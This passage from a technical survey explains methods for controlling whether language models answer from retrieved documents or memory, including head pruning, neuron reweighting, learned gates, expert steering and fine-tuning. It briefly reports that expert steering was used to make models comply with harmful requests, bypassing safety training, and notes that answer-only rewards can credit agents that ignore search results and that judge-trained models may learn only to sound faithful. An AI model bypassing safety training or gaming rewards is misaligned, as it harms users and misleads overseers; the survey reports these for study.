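All of these methods need an SAE for each layer they edit, and KPI needs one for every layer in the range it searches. Zhao and colleagues trained their own for Llama2-7B, which took about 300 hours per layer on an A100 graphics card and 10 billion tokens of text, so the four layers they edited would have taken about 1,200 hours. Other researchers can reuse a published SAE for any purpose, but for models with 70 billion parameters or more, Zhang and colleagues found SAEs for only a few scattered layers.

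The quality of the SAE also matters. Zhang and colleagues attribute Llama-3.1-8B's low scores on NQ-Swap to weak features. Single features, SpARE and KPI all did worse on that dataset than on Macnoise.

It is also uncertain whether the extra step is worth the effort. Lamsiyah and colleagues advise trying a plain steering vector before using an SAE. In one benchmark they cite, on controlling the language of the reply, a plain vector scored 84.5 and an SAE-based one 42.3, though the two acted at different layers. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) found that SAE steering toward a named topic works much better when researchers label the features from datasets instead of asking a language model to describe them, but even then it did not fully match prompting.

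The conflict tests cover a narrow range of tasks. Zhang and colleagues limited their prompts to 256 tokens, and the answers in NQ-Swap and Macnoise are short. Both SpARE and KPI edit only the last token of the prompt, from which the model predicts the first word of its reply. In a short answer, that word often determines whether the answer follows the document or the model's memory. A reply of several paragraphs involves many such choices, and a single edit before the first word may not influence the later ones. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether SpARE works for long replies or for questions that take several steps.

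Neither method determines which source is right. *The Mechanics of Interference*, by Giannetti, Trappolini and colleagues, comes closer by using SAE features to repair answers that misleading documents have spoiled. But according to Lamsiyah and colleagues, this repair method adjusts the features until the model produces an answer already known to be correct. It can therefore show that a repair is possible, but an operator who does not know the answer cannot use it.

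## Intervening on attention heads and feed-forward layers

Steering vectors and feature edits add something new to the hidden state. Other methods change how much the model's own attention heads and feed-forward layers contribute to it. These methods build on Yu and colleagues' hypothesis that heads copying from the document compete with heads and feed-forward layers supplying memorised facts. If this is right, an operator could suppress one side so that the other determines the answer.

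### Context heads and memory heads

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, developed this hypothesis using GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, two older open models, and prompts like the Lyon one. They zeroed the outputs of a few neighbouring layers at a time and measured how the probability of the answer changed. Zeroing early feed-forward layers had a large effect, while zeroing late ones had very little. Attention mattered most in the middle and late layers, at the last token of the prompt.

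They then stopped the last token from attending to particular words. The results suggest that the token first picks up the relation in the question ("capital"), then the subject ("France"), then the answer. When the model was going to answer from memory, hiding the passage's "Lyon" made Paris more probable, but hiding the passage's "France" made Paris less probable. So the false sentence also helps the model recall the true answer, presumably because the early feed-forward layers have already added facts about France to that word's hidden state.

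Individual attention heads seemed to specialise in the final step. Jin and colleagues scored all 1,200 heads of GPT-2 XL and took the top 5 percent for the memory answer and the top 5 percent for the document answer. They called these groups memory heads and context heads, because each mainly extracted its own answer. They argue that the conflict arises where the outputs of the two groups meet. Yu and colleagues had earlier scaled single heads of this kind to make the model give the document answer more often.

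### Pruning heads with PH3

PH3, the method of Jin and colleagues, switches off the heads that work against the desired answer. To score heads for the document answer, it runs the model three times:

1. Run the original prompt and record the output of every head.
2. Run the prompt again with a meaningless placeholder instead of "Lyon", and record the outputs again.
3. Run the original prompt with every head fixed at its output from step 1, except for one head, which gets its output from step 2.

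With $p$ for the probabilities in the first run and $\tilde p$ for those in the third, the score of head $h$ is an average over many prompts:

$$S_{\text{doc}}(h) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(p(\text{doc}) - p(\text{mem})\big) - \big(\tilde p(\text{doc}) - \tilde p(\text{mem})\big)\Big]$$

Suppose Lyon normally leads Paris by 0.10, but trails by 0.10 when one head's output is replaced with its output from the placeholder prompt. That head scores 0.20, so it supports the document answer. A head with a negative score works against that answer. To score heads for the memory answer, the program replaces the country's name instead and swaps the two answers in the formula.

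PH3 then sets the output of the lowest-scoring heads to zero. It trains no weights, but it uses 200 examples to choose what share of the heads to remove. Removing about 5 percent, or 60 heads in GPT-2 XL, usually worked well.

The table shows the published results on capitals, averaged over eight models with up to 13 billion parameters. Each column gives the percentage of answers of the intended kind.

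| Method | Aiming for the document | Aiming for memory |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 49.7 |
| Instruction | 85.3 | 20.8 |
| Context-aware decoding | 77.7 | not tested |
| PH3 | 88.8 | 93.7 |
| PH3 and instruction | 98.4 | not tested |

PH3 is barely better than an instruction at getting models to follow the document, so its advantage is in getting them to answer from memory. Telling the models to ignore the context and use their memory more than halved the share of answers from memory, probably because most of the models had not been trained to follow instructions.

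The heads chosen using facts about capitals also worked for other facts, but unevenly. On questions about which continent a country is in, PH3 raised LLaMA2-7B's memory answers from 30.9 to 90.5 percent. In LLaMA2-13B, pruning removed many document answers but restored few memory answers. Document answers fell from 93.3 to 45.4 percent, while memory answers rose only from 5.6 to 11.9 percent, so over 40 percent of the replies matched neither.

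Jin and colleagues also tried PH3 on 1,000 Natural Questions items with five retrieved passages each. Averaged over three models, the share of replies containing the correct answer rose from 50.6 to 55.4 percent. They report a gain of 6.2 points, but that figure includes the effect of an added instruction, which raised the share by 2.4 points by itself. They did not test how pruning affects other abilities, and they warn that the removed heads may have other functions.

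### Heads that change sides

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested whether attention heads keep their roles when the prompt changes. For each fact, they wrote three kinds of prompt: one with no false statement, one with a single false sentence, and one with a paragraph elaborating on the false claim (for example, that Beijing is the capital of France and its landmarks attract visitors from around the globe).

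Removing nearly any layer's attention or feed-forward block made the memory answer less likely when the prompt contained no false statement, and more likely when it contained a false paragraph. Removing the attention block made the memory answer more likely in all three kinds of prompt for only six of Gemma-2B's 26 layers, and removing the feed-forward block did so for only one.

Removing single heads also had inconsistent effects. The table shows the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the document answer when there was one false sentence, and the effect of removing them when there was a false paragraph.

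| Layer and head | Change with one false sentence | Change with a false paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| 15, 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| 9, 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| 13, 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

Two of the four heads have the opposite effect in the longer text, regardless of how they are labelled. Li, Chen and Tong call all four "context heads", but by Jin and colleagues' definition, a head is a "memory head" if removing it makes the model favour the document.

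They also found that the effects of removing several heads are not additive. They ranked heads by how much removing each one alone raised the probability of the memory answer when the model was given a false paragraph. That probability was 0.03 in the intact model. It rose to 0.12 without the top head and 0.24 without the top three, but only to 0.14 without the top ten.

The likely reason is that each head's input depends on the outputs of earlier heads. Removing an early head changes the input to later ones, which may then behave differently. PH3's scoring cannot detect this effect because its third run holds all the other heads fixed. When PH3 prunes the model, the outputs of those heads can change.

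A toy model with two layers and one head per layer shows how this can happen. The first head records which word came before each word. The second head has learned two tasks: it copies the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word, and it recalls the fact stored for a subject. When a prompt triggers both tasks, the model gives the memory answer if

$$e^{C_1} C_3 < e^{C_2} C_4$$

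Here $C_1$ and $C_2$ set how strongly the second head attends to the word to copy and to the subject, and $C_3$ and $C_4$ set how strongly it writes the corresponding answers. Under simplifying assumptions, ordinary training produces such a mixed head.

If the model copies from the context rather than recalling the fact, both heads look like context heads. Removing only the first prevents the second from finding the word to copy, so the second head recalls the fact instead. A method that removes both to promote the memory answer therefore deletes that answer.

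### JuICE and its two runs

JuICE, short for Just Run Twice, avoids this problem by recording what the heads do before it changes anything:

1. Take four example facts, each in all three kinds of prompt. Scale every head up and down, one at a time, and measure how the probability of the desired answer changes.
2. Discard any head that lowers this probability in any kind of prompt. Of the rest, keep the best few for scaling up and the best few for scaling down. The researchers kept five per set in small models and ten in larger ones.
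3. For a new prompt, run the model normally and save the outputs of the chosen heads.
4. Run the model on the same prompt again, adding a multiple of the saved output to each chosen head's new output.

If $a_h^{(1)}$ is the output of head $h$ in the first run and $a_h^{(2)}$ its output in the second, the edit is

$$a_h^{(2)} \leftarrow a_h^{(2)} + \beta\, a_h^{(1)}$$

where $\beta$ is positive for the heads to scale up and negative for those to scale down.

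In the toy model, the second head writes Lyon in the first run. In the second run, the program cancels the first head, so the second head writes Paris. With $\beta = -1$, JuICE subtracts the Lyon output saved from the first run and leaves Paris in place. Scaling the head within a single run would have subtracted Paris.

JuICE trains no weights, but it needs more than four labelled examples because the researchers chose the values of $\beta$ on a separate validation set.

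The next table gives the percentage of true answers, averaged over six kinds of fact. All the heads came from questions about capitals.

| Model | Method | No false statement | One false sentence | False paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | None | 78.1 | 11.3 | 0.2 |
| | PH3 | 61.2 | 41.1 | 42.4 |
| | JuICE's heads, one run | 76.7 | 59.4 | 52.7 |
| | JuICE | 79.1 | 75.3 | 73.4 |
| Llama3-8B | None | 78.7 | 11.0 | 0.4 |
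| | PH3 | 80.7 | 78.1 | 39.2 |
| | JuICE's heads, one run | 80.2 | 77.4 | 73.7 |
| | JuICE | 84.5 | 84.2 | 84.7 |

JuICE outperforms PH3 most on false paragraphs, where the unaltered models almost never gave the true answer. PH3's pruning also had a side effect that Jin and colleagues had not measured. It cut Gemma-2B's accuracy at naming book authors from 73.0 to 33.3 percent when the prompt contained no false statement.

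The gains are smaller in some other models. Phi-2 reached 50.2 percent on false paragraphs, but only 2.1 percent when the question was about company headquarters. Rewording the prompts lowered Llama3-8B's accuracy on both kinds of conflict to about 71 percent, still far above the 2 percent or less it scored without JuICE.

JuICE is less convincing as a way to make models follow the document. It raised Llama3-8B's average over five tests from 43.4 to 66.8 percent, but more than 40 percent of that gain came from a test of altered proverbs, the same task the researchers had used to choose the heads. The model's score on that test rose from 24.5 to 75.4 percent. On NQ-Swap, its score rose from 18.5 to 35.3 percent, close to the 34.7 percent it reached with context-aware decoding. For three of the six models, context-aware decoding did clearly better on NQ-Swap. StableLM, for example, scored 37.0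 percent with context-aware decoding and 13.0 percent with JuICE.

Li, Chen and Tong expect the second run to slow the model only slightly, but give no timings. Both of JuICE's runs include the document, whereas context-aware decoding leaves it out of its extra run, so JuICE could need more compute when documents are long.

#### Whether the two kinds of head exist

These findings show that classifying heads as context heads or memory heads is not a reliable guide to pruning. Removing heads that were labelled using one-sentence conflicts may have the opposite of the intended effect on a longer document, and removing more heads can undo the benefit of removing a few.

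The findings are weaker evidence against the idea that heads specialise. Removing a head measures its total effect, including how every later layer responds, so head 9, 3 might do the same thing in both kinds of prompt while the later layers respond differently. Applying PH3's three-run scoring to both kinds of prompt would help show whether the difference comes from the head or from the later layers. The analysis also comes mainly from one small model and one type of fact. JuICE works only because some heads do push in the same direction in all three kinds of prompt.

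An experiment by Jin and colleagues also suggests that the source of an answer depends on the prompt. When they gave GPT-2 XL one true and one false sentence, it gave the true answer 97.6 percent of the time, but it copied that answer from the true sentence instead of recalling it from the country's name. So it is safer to treat "context head" as describing what a head does in a given kind of prompt than as a permanent property of the head.

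### Reweighting single neurons

Each neuron in a feed-forward layer is one number in the layer's intermediate vector. In *IRCAN*, Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons that help a model use its context and multiplied those neurons' weights.

For each neuron, the program records its value without the document, $v_{\text{without}}$, and with it, $v_{\text{with}}$. It then supplies the document and moves the neuron gradually from the first value to the second, adding up the effect on the probability $P$ of the document answer:

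$$\mathrm{Attr} = (v_{\text{with}} - v_{\text{without}}) \int_0^1 P'\big(v_{\text{without}} + s\,(v_{\text{with}} - v_{\text{without}})\big)\, ds$$

As written, the integral simplifies to $P(v_{\text{with}}) - P(v_{\text{without}})$. The score is therefore how much the probability of the document answer would fall if this one neuron went back to its value without the document. The program approximates the integral in 20 steps.

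IRCAN takes up to 20 top-scoring neurons from each example and keeps those that recur most often across examples. It then multiplies the weights of 1 to 16 of these neurons by a factor between 2 and 20. It uses no gradient training, but the researchers used half of each dataset to choose the number of neurons and the factor.

The method raised accuracy on MemoTrap, the proverb test, from 24.5 to 56.1 percent in LLaMA-2-7B and from 20.3 to 47.8 percent in LLaMA-3-8B. Strengthening the same number of random neurons had almost no effect. In Gemma-2B, however, the method raised accuracy only from 23.2 to 24.7 percent. It also had little effect on the instruction-tuned LLaMA-3-8B when multiple-choice questions came with a passage arguing for a wrong option. On one such set, it raised the share of answers that followed the passage from 39.9 to 42.7 percent, while an opinion prompt raised it to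 60.2 percent.

Shi, Jin and colleagues' results include large losses in general abilities, although they write that the change rarely affects them. LLaMA-3-8B's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 50.7 to 36.9 percent, and LLaMA-2-13B's from 23.1 to 12.4. The instruction-tuned LLaMA-3-8B lost 8 points on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam. The multiplied weights affect every prompt, so an operator would need to restore their original values for tasks without a document.

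Most of the chosen neurons are in the last layers. Jin and colleagues found that removing late feed-forward layers barely changed GPT-2 XL's predictions. Both results can be true, because amplifying a neuron's output to several times its normal size may change the answer even if removing the neuron has little effect.

### A learned gate for each feed-forward layer

IRCAN makes the same change for every input. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SPARK*, a paper that first appeared in June 2026 under the name SHIFT, instead train a small gate for each feed-forward layer. The gate reads the current hidden state $x$ and decides how much the layer may add:

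$$g_l = 2\,\sigma\big(w_l \cdot x + b_l\big), \qquad x \leftarrow x + g_l\,\mathrm{FFN}_l(x)$$

$\sigma$ is again the logistic function, so the gate multiplies a layer's output by a factor between 0 and 2. Training starts with $w_l$ and $b_l$ at zero, which makes every gate equal to 1 and leaves the model unchanged. Only the gates are trained. In Llama-3.1-8B they have 131,000 parameters, or 0.0016 percent of the model.

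To build the training data, the researchers ask the model each question five times without a document and take the majority answer. They then choose passages much as Choi and colleagues did for CARE, supplying the right answer only when the model's memory is wrong. The model writes four replies to each prompt, and reinforcement learning strengthens the gate settings that produced the better ones. A reply earns up to one point for using the required format and one for matching the correct answer. Qwen3-8B needed 14,265 training examples.

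On six ordinary question sets, the average score for word overlap with the correct answer rose from 56.0 to 67.0 in Qwen3-1.7B, but only from 75.1 to 75.9 in Qwen3-8B. Much of the smaller model's gain has little to do with choosing a source. On three of these sets, training with the format reward alone raised the average from 59.9 with plain retrieval to 65.2, and the full method raised it to 69.1. With gates that could not respond to the input, the average was only 60.2, which supports making the gates depend on the hidden state.

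A breakdown for Qwen3-8B shows where its gain comes from. The figures are averages over the six sets.

| Situation | Without gates | With SPARK |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and passage both right | 84.8 | 85.5 |
| Memory right, passage wrong | 40.5 | 52.0 |
| Memory wrong, passage right | 66.1 | 66.1 |

In this model, the gates mainly help the model ignore bad passages, although the paper presents SPARK as a way to make answers more faithful to retrieved text. Many of these passages are irrelevant rather than false. In one example from the smaller model, the question is about the footballer Joe Ford and the passage is about Peter Ford. The table is therefore weak evidence that SPARK can help a model resist a document that supports a wrong answer.

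On ConFiQA, where the correct answer is the one given in a false passage, Qwen3-8B improved from 21.3 to 30.3 percent on multi-step questions with one false fact, and by less than 3 points on the benchmark's other two parts. Answers must match exactly, so some of the improvement may come from tidier formatting.

The side effects are small. MMLU accuracy fell by 1.2 points in Qwen3-1.7B and 0.1 in Qwen3-8B, while fine-tuning all the weights lowered it by up to 5.1 points. Li, Huang and colleagues also ran IRCAN on the ordinary question sets, where it scored below plain retrieval on both models.

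### Switching experts on and off

Many recent large models replace each feed-forward layer with a set of smaller networks called experts. For every token, a router scores the experts and uses only the highest-scoring few. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for instance, uses 8 of the 128 experts in each layer. *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) changes which experts the router picks.

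They ran models on questions from SQuAD, once with the Wikipedia passage and once without it. For each expert, they compared how often the router chose it for the tokens of the question:

$$\Delta = \text{rate}_{\text{with}} - \text{rate}_{\text{without}}$$

To make a model follow documents, the method raises the scores of the experts with the highest $\Delta$ to just above the router's maximum and lowers the scores of those with the lowest $\Delta$ to just below its minimum. The router then chooses experts as usual, so others still contribute. The method needs no training.

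The table gives the percentage of replies faithful to the supplied text, before and after steering.

| Test | Qwen3-30B-A3B | GPT-OSS-120B | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False passages, FaithEval | 52 → 57 | 35 → 42 | 68 → 70 |
| False passages, CF-TriviaQA | 81 → 85 | 52 → 64 | 82 → 82 |
| False sentences, MQuAKE | 81 → 97 | 83 → 97 | 97 → 94 |
| Passage lacks the answer | 47 → 59 | 37 → 43 | 26 → 38 |
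| Documents disagree | 28 → 45 | 74 → 88 | 40 → 45 |
| MCTest, no conflict | 95 → 95 | 95 → 98 | 84 → 83 |

The gains are moderate on tests with false passages and larger on some other tests. When the documents disagree, a reply counts as faithful only if it acknowledges the disagreement, so switching experts seems to make models more likely to mention a conflict.

Comparing prompts with and without a passage may select experts that respond to the presence of any passage, as with the steering vectors that Lou and colleagues built from irrelevant text. MCTest, the check for side effects, asks about short stories supplied in the prompt, so it cannot show whether steering damages the model's memory. Fayyaz and colleagues also used the technique to make models comply with harmful requests, so letting users control the router gives them a way around the model's safety training.

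## Fine-tuning for faithfulness to retrieved documents

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples, so that afterwards the model needs no special prompt, second run or edit. What the model learns depends on the examples. Most assistants go through instruction tuning, which trains a raw text predictor on requests paired with good replies. This stage often makes models less likely to follow a document that conflicts with their memory, even though many of the training requests include documents.

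### Why instruction tuning can weaken reliance on documents

In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) repeatedly tested Llama2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B on false passages during instruction tuning on three common datasets. They wrote altered biographies of 500 real people and 400 questions about invented world events, and used the proverb test MemoTrap.

Reliance on the document first rose and then fell. As Llama2-7B trained on the TULU dataset, the share of its answers that followed the document rose from 40 to almost 90 percent on the invented events, then gradually declined. On the proverbs, the share rose from 40 to 70 percent before falling. The proverbs peak came well before the model had seen the whole dataset once, and scores on standard benchmarks kept improving long after it, so the decline is not ordinary overfitting. Reliance fell even when the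 prompt told the model to put the document first.

Three experiments, mostly with the Alpaca dataset, narrowed down the cause:

- The researchers removed the 5 percent of examples that named countries or capitals, then tested the model on false passages about capitals. Reliance still fell, so the model was not simply learning the tested facts.
- They kept only the examples that came with a document, about 30 percent of the data. Reliance still fell. It also fell in training on SQuAD, where every passage contains the answer word for word.
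- They removed the quarter of the examples whose answers the model could best predict without the document. Reliance then barely fell, and on SQuAD it did not fall at all.

The damage therefore comes mainly from examples where the document and the model's memory agree. If a model is asked which country Lionel Messi plays for and is given a document about his career, it can answer correctly without using the document.

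These examples matter late in training because a question's gradient shrinks as the model learns to answer it. When the loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct token, the gradient on that token's logit has magnitude $1-p$. Suppose the model starts with $p = 0.01$ on a question that needs the document and $p = 0.90$ on the Messi question. The magnitudes are 0.99 and 0.10, so the first question dominates and the model learns to read documents. Once the model reaches $p = 0.95$ on that question, the magnitude there is only 0.05. The Messi question now has the larger gradient, and the model can improve on it by relying on memory.

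Goyal and colleagues proved that this can happen in a transformer with one layer and one attention head. In the notation used here, they track

$$M^{(t)} = \frac{p_{\text{doc}}}{p_{\text{doc}} + p_{\text{mem}}}$$

after $t$ training steps, where $p_{\text{doc}}$ and $p_{\text{mem}}$ are the probabilities of the two answers to a conflict question. For a suitable step size, $M^{(1)}$ is greater than both $M^{(0)}$ and $M^{(2)}$. The proof covers two steps, freezes the weights that store facts, and assumes that at least half the examples need the document. It shows that the mechanism is possible, but the filtering experiments are better evidence that it operates in real models.

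Comparisons of finished models give mixed results. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models in three families followed a terse false statement much less often than their base versions did, though some of the difference came from replies that gave neither answer. With a coherent passage, the gap nearly vanished, and both versions followed it 88 to 100 percent of the time. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) also found that instruction tuning usually lowered agreement with the supplied text, but the tuned Qwen3-8B agreed with it 18.1 percent more than the base model. In *CUB* (2025), instruction-tuned models were worse at using short false statements but better at handling conflicting or irrelevant passages from another dataset, many of which required the model to abstain. These comparisons can't show the rise and fall itself because they measure only the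 start and end of training.

In *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) found that only a small share of replies in three instruction datasets depended on text the user had supplied. They marked those examples with an indicator during training, so that the model learned to associate the indicator with using the supplied text closely. This improved results on tasks that depend on a document.

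### Training on false passages

A more direct remedy is to add examples in which memory gives the wrong answer. If both the passage and the training target give Lyon as the capital of France, the model cannot reduce its loss by recalling Paris. Longpre and colleagues had already trained on passages altered this way. However, a model trained only on passages that contain the answer may also extract an answer from passages that don't.

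Knowledge-aware fine-tuning (KAFT), which Li, Rawat and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, developed at Google, trains for both situations. It ranks the sources: a relevant document comes first, then the model's memory, then an irrelevant document. If $M$ is the original model, $M'$ the fine-tuned one, $q$ the question and $c$ the passage, the targets are

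$$M'(c, q) = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } c \text{ supports an answer } a \\ M(q) & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

The answer $a$ may be true or false. When the passage doesn't help, the target is whatever the original model answers without a passage, even if that is wrong. Each target ends with a label such as "from context" or "irrelevant context", showing the user where the answer came from. In one altered passage, Roger Waters reunited with his Rolling Stones bandmates. KAFT answers that Waters and Dave Gilmour were in the Rolling Stones, while the original model answers Pink Floyd.

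The researchers built the data from four question sets and trained T5 models of 3 and 11 billion parameters and PaLM models of up to 540 billion. They tested the models on altered passages about facts that all five original models knew. The largest KAFT model gave the document's answer 24 times as often as the same model after standard fine-tuning, and did about as well on ordinary questions. It was also six times as likely to avoid taking an answer from an irrelevant passage. This second test only checks that the answer's words are mostly absent from the passage, so a wrong answer can pass.

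Other changes besides adding false passages also helped. The next table shows how often versions trained without false passages gave the document's answer on altered passages, and what share of the supposedly relevant TriviaQA passages in their training data did not support the answer.

| Training data | Unsupported answers | PaLM 62B | T5 11B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 63% | 15% | 37% |
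| KAFT, loose filter | 35% | 20% | 51% |
| KAFT, strict filter | 5% | 33% | 54% |
| KAFT, TriviaQA removed | 0% | 52% | 69% |

A model trained to give answers that its passages don't contain learns to ignore passages. This fits Chen and colleagues' earlier finding that reader models trained on poor search results answered from memory more often. The last row also drops a whole dataset, so the noise may not explain the entire difference.

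DisentQA, which Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues developed independently in 2022, also uses altered passages but trains the model to give two answers at once, one from the passage and one from memory. For the Lyon passage, the model should ideally give Lyon as the passage's answer and Paris as its own. The user or a later program can then see the conflict and choose between them.

Fine-tuning helps less when the model must reason from a false premise than when it only has to repeat one. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025), fine-tuning raised accuracy from 60–75 percent to about 90 percent when the premise added new information, but left it near the 50 percent expected from guessing when the premise contradicted the model's memory.

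### Context-DPO

Unlike training on correct answers alone, preference fine-tuning shows the model which mistake to avoid, because each example pairs a good reply with a bad one. Context-DPO, the method of Bi and colleagues, takes its pairs from their ConFiQA benchmark of 18,000 questions. Software creates the faithful reply by turning a question's altered chain of facts into sentences and adding the conclusion. It creates the bad reply, which the researchers call stubborn, in the same way from the true chain.

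In the item about the footballer Bobby Moore, the pair runs as follows:

| | Moore's citizenship | Head of state | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful reply (preferred) | United States | Željko Komšić | Željko Komšić |
| Stubborn reply (rejected) | United Kingdom | Charles III | Charles III |

Training uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method for learning from such pairs. Its loss is

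$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{doc}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{doc}} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{mem}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{mem}} \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the passage and question, $y_{\text{doc}}$ is the faithful reply and $y_{\text{mem}}$ is the stubborn one. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained gives to reply $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is that probability for a frozen copy of the original model. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ sets how closely the model stays to the original.

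At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The loss depends only on the ratio of the faithful reply's probability to the stubborn reply's, and it falls as that ratio rises. Doubling the faithful reply's probability and halving the stubborn reply's therefore lowers the loss exactly as much as halving the faithful reply's and cutting the stubborn reply's to an eighth. In the second case both replies become less likely, and the probability they lose can go to replies that match neither source.

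The table shows the share of document answers, averaged over ConFiQA's three parts. "Supervised" means ordinary fine-tuning on the faithful replies alone.

| Model | Original | Opinion-and-instruction prompt | Supervised | Context-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 48.6% | 60.0% | 49.7% | 66.4% |
| Llama3-8B | 29.4% | 23.2% | 31.0% | 57.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.0% | 40.0% | 25.1% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.6% | 44.1% | 19.4% | 63.5% |

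The training and test questions were built the same way, so some of the gain could come from learning ConFiQA's style. But Context-DPO also worked on Natural Questions passages with swapped answers, where it raised how often Llama2-7B gave the document's answer from 50.8 to 88.9 percent and cut how often it answered from memory from 40.9 to 1.4 percent. It also made models better at applying stated changes to facts in MQuAKE, a set of multi-step questions.

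Bi and colleagues conclude from the supervised column that ordinary fine-tuning can't teach this behaviour and that training on preference pairs can. A later paper by Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, casts doubt on the first claim. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B on 10,000 examples of their own, and its accuracy on ConFiQA rose from 58.2 to 70.3 percent, close to the 72.9 percent they measured for Context-DPO. The data and settings differed between the two studies, so supervised training probably failed almost completely in the first because of how it was done.

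In the same comparison, the models were also tested on FaithEval's multiple-choice questions about passages containing false science. Llama3-8B's rate of following the passage fell from 52.0 percent to 37.5 percent after Context-DPO and to 43.0 percent after supervised training. Training on one kind of conflict can thus make a model less faithful on another.

### Reinforcement learning with CANOE

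Context-DPO needs a good and a bad reply written for every question, whereas in reinforcement learning the model writes its own replies and a program scores them. Si and colleagues use reinforcement learning in CANOE to train for both short and long answers. They took facts from Wikidata and had GPT-4o write passages and questions around them, 10,000 in all. Some passages state the answer plainly, some require two to four steps to reach it, some are mixed with passages about other questions, and some are false.

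For each question, the model writes out its reasoning, then a long answer in full sentences, then a short answer of a few words. A reply can earn three rewards of one point each:

- The short answer exactly matches the answer in the passage.
- The long answer is good enough to replace the passage. The program gives the model the long answer in place of the passage, asks the question again, and awards the point if the new short answer is right.
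- The reply uses the required format.

The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares several replies to the same question. If the $G$ replies earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, reply $i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

With rewards of 3, 2, 2 and 1, the advantages are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4, so training makes the first reply more likely and the last less likely. The full objective, which training maximises, is

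$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(w_i A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(w_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\right]$$

where $w_i$ is the reply's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The clip function keeps this ratio within $\epsilon$ of 1 so that no single update is too large. The last term penalises distance from the original model, with weight $\beta$.

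The second reward was essential, because a model trained with ordinary GRPO on the short answers alone learned to copy fragments of the passage even when asked for a summary. GPT-4o rated its long answers 23.5, compared with 64.3 for the original model's and 79.7 for CANOE's.

A long answer that contains the right fact and three invented ones can still get the full reward, because the model needs only the right fact to answer the question again. No reward measures whether the reasoning used the passage. When a passage is false, the target is the false answer, so the model never gets a higher reward for noticing the error.

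CANOE raised Llama3-8B's accuracy from 49.1 to 79.8 percent on ConFiQA questions where every fact in the passage was false, and from 52.0 to 74.6 percent on FaithEval. The paper's headline average gain of 22.6 points across 11 tests overstates the improvement in following documents, because it scores short-answer questions by exact match. On one set of true passages, exact matches rose from 11.4 to 82.7 percent, but the share of replies containing the right answer rose only from 59.3 to 84.9 percent, because the original model often gave the right answer within a sentence. The average gain is 16.2 points when any reply containing the right answer counts as correct.

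The trained 8-billion-parameter model also beat GPT-4o on the overall average, 73.6 to 65.3, but mainly because it did better on tests with false passages. With ordinary retrieved passages, its replies contained the right answer 51.7 percent of the time, compared with 57.8 percent for GPT-4o. GPT-4o also scored higher on all three tests of long answers. Replacing CANOE's false training passages with true ones reduced its 31-point gain on short answers by about 5 points, so most of the gain came from the rest of the training.

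### Rewarding the reasoning of search agents

The missing check on reasoning is more serious for search agents, which write a thought, send a query to a search engine, read the results, and repeat until they answer. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct final answer. In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) checked whether each query follows from the thought before it, whether the next thought properly uses the search results, and whether the final answer follows from the last thought. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged the use of the results.

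Agents trained on final answers did worst on this second question. On HotpotQA, a set of multi-step questions, the agent Search-R1 made proper use of the results in 56.4 percent of its thoughts, and the best agent tested did so in 58.6 percent. Accuracy was a poor predictor of proper use. Two versions of Search-R1 answered 48.0 and 48.8 percent of Natural Questions items correctly, but the judge approved 68.5 percent of the first version's thoughts and only 24.1 percent of the second's. A reward for correct answers would score these two agents almost the same, and it gives full credit to an agent that ignores the results and recalls the answer from memory.

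VERITAS, a training method from Zhou, Feng and colleagues, adds rewards for faithful steps. Compared with Search-R1, their agent improved by around 14 percent in its use of the search results and by 7.7 percent in how well its last thought supported the answer. It also answered more questions correctly. A model trained on a judge's scores might learn only to sound faithful, so the gain in accuracy is useful evidence. The reward model is an imperfect judge, and on Natural Questions its judgments about the use of the results matched Claude's in 73 to 96 percent of cases, depending on the agent. The rewards also measure agreement with the search results, whether or not those results are true.

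### Long answers

A reply of several paragraphs can follow the document on the main point and still add details from memory. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2025) measures this by giving the model a list of short factual claims and requiring a reply that adds no others. In the full version of the task, the reply must include every claim on the list. In the partial version, it may leave some out.

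One language model extracts the claims $C'$ from the reply, and another checks them against the supplied claims $C$. The scores are

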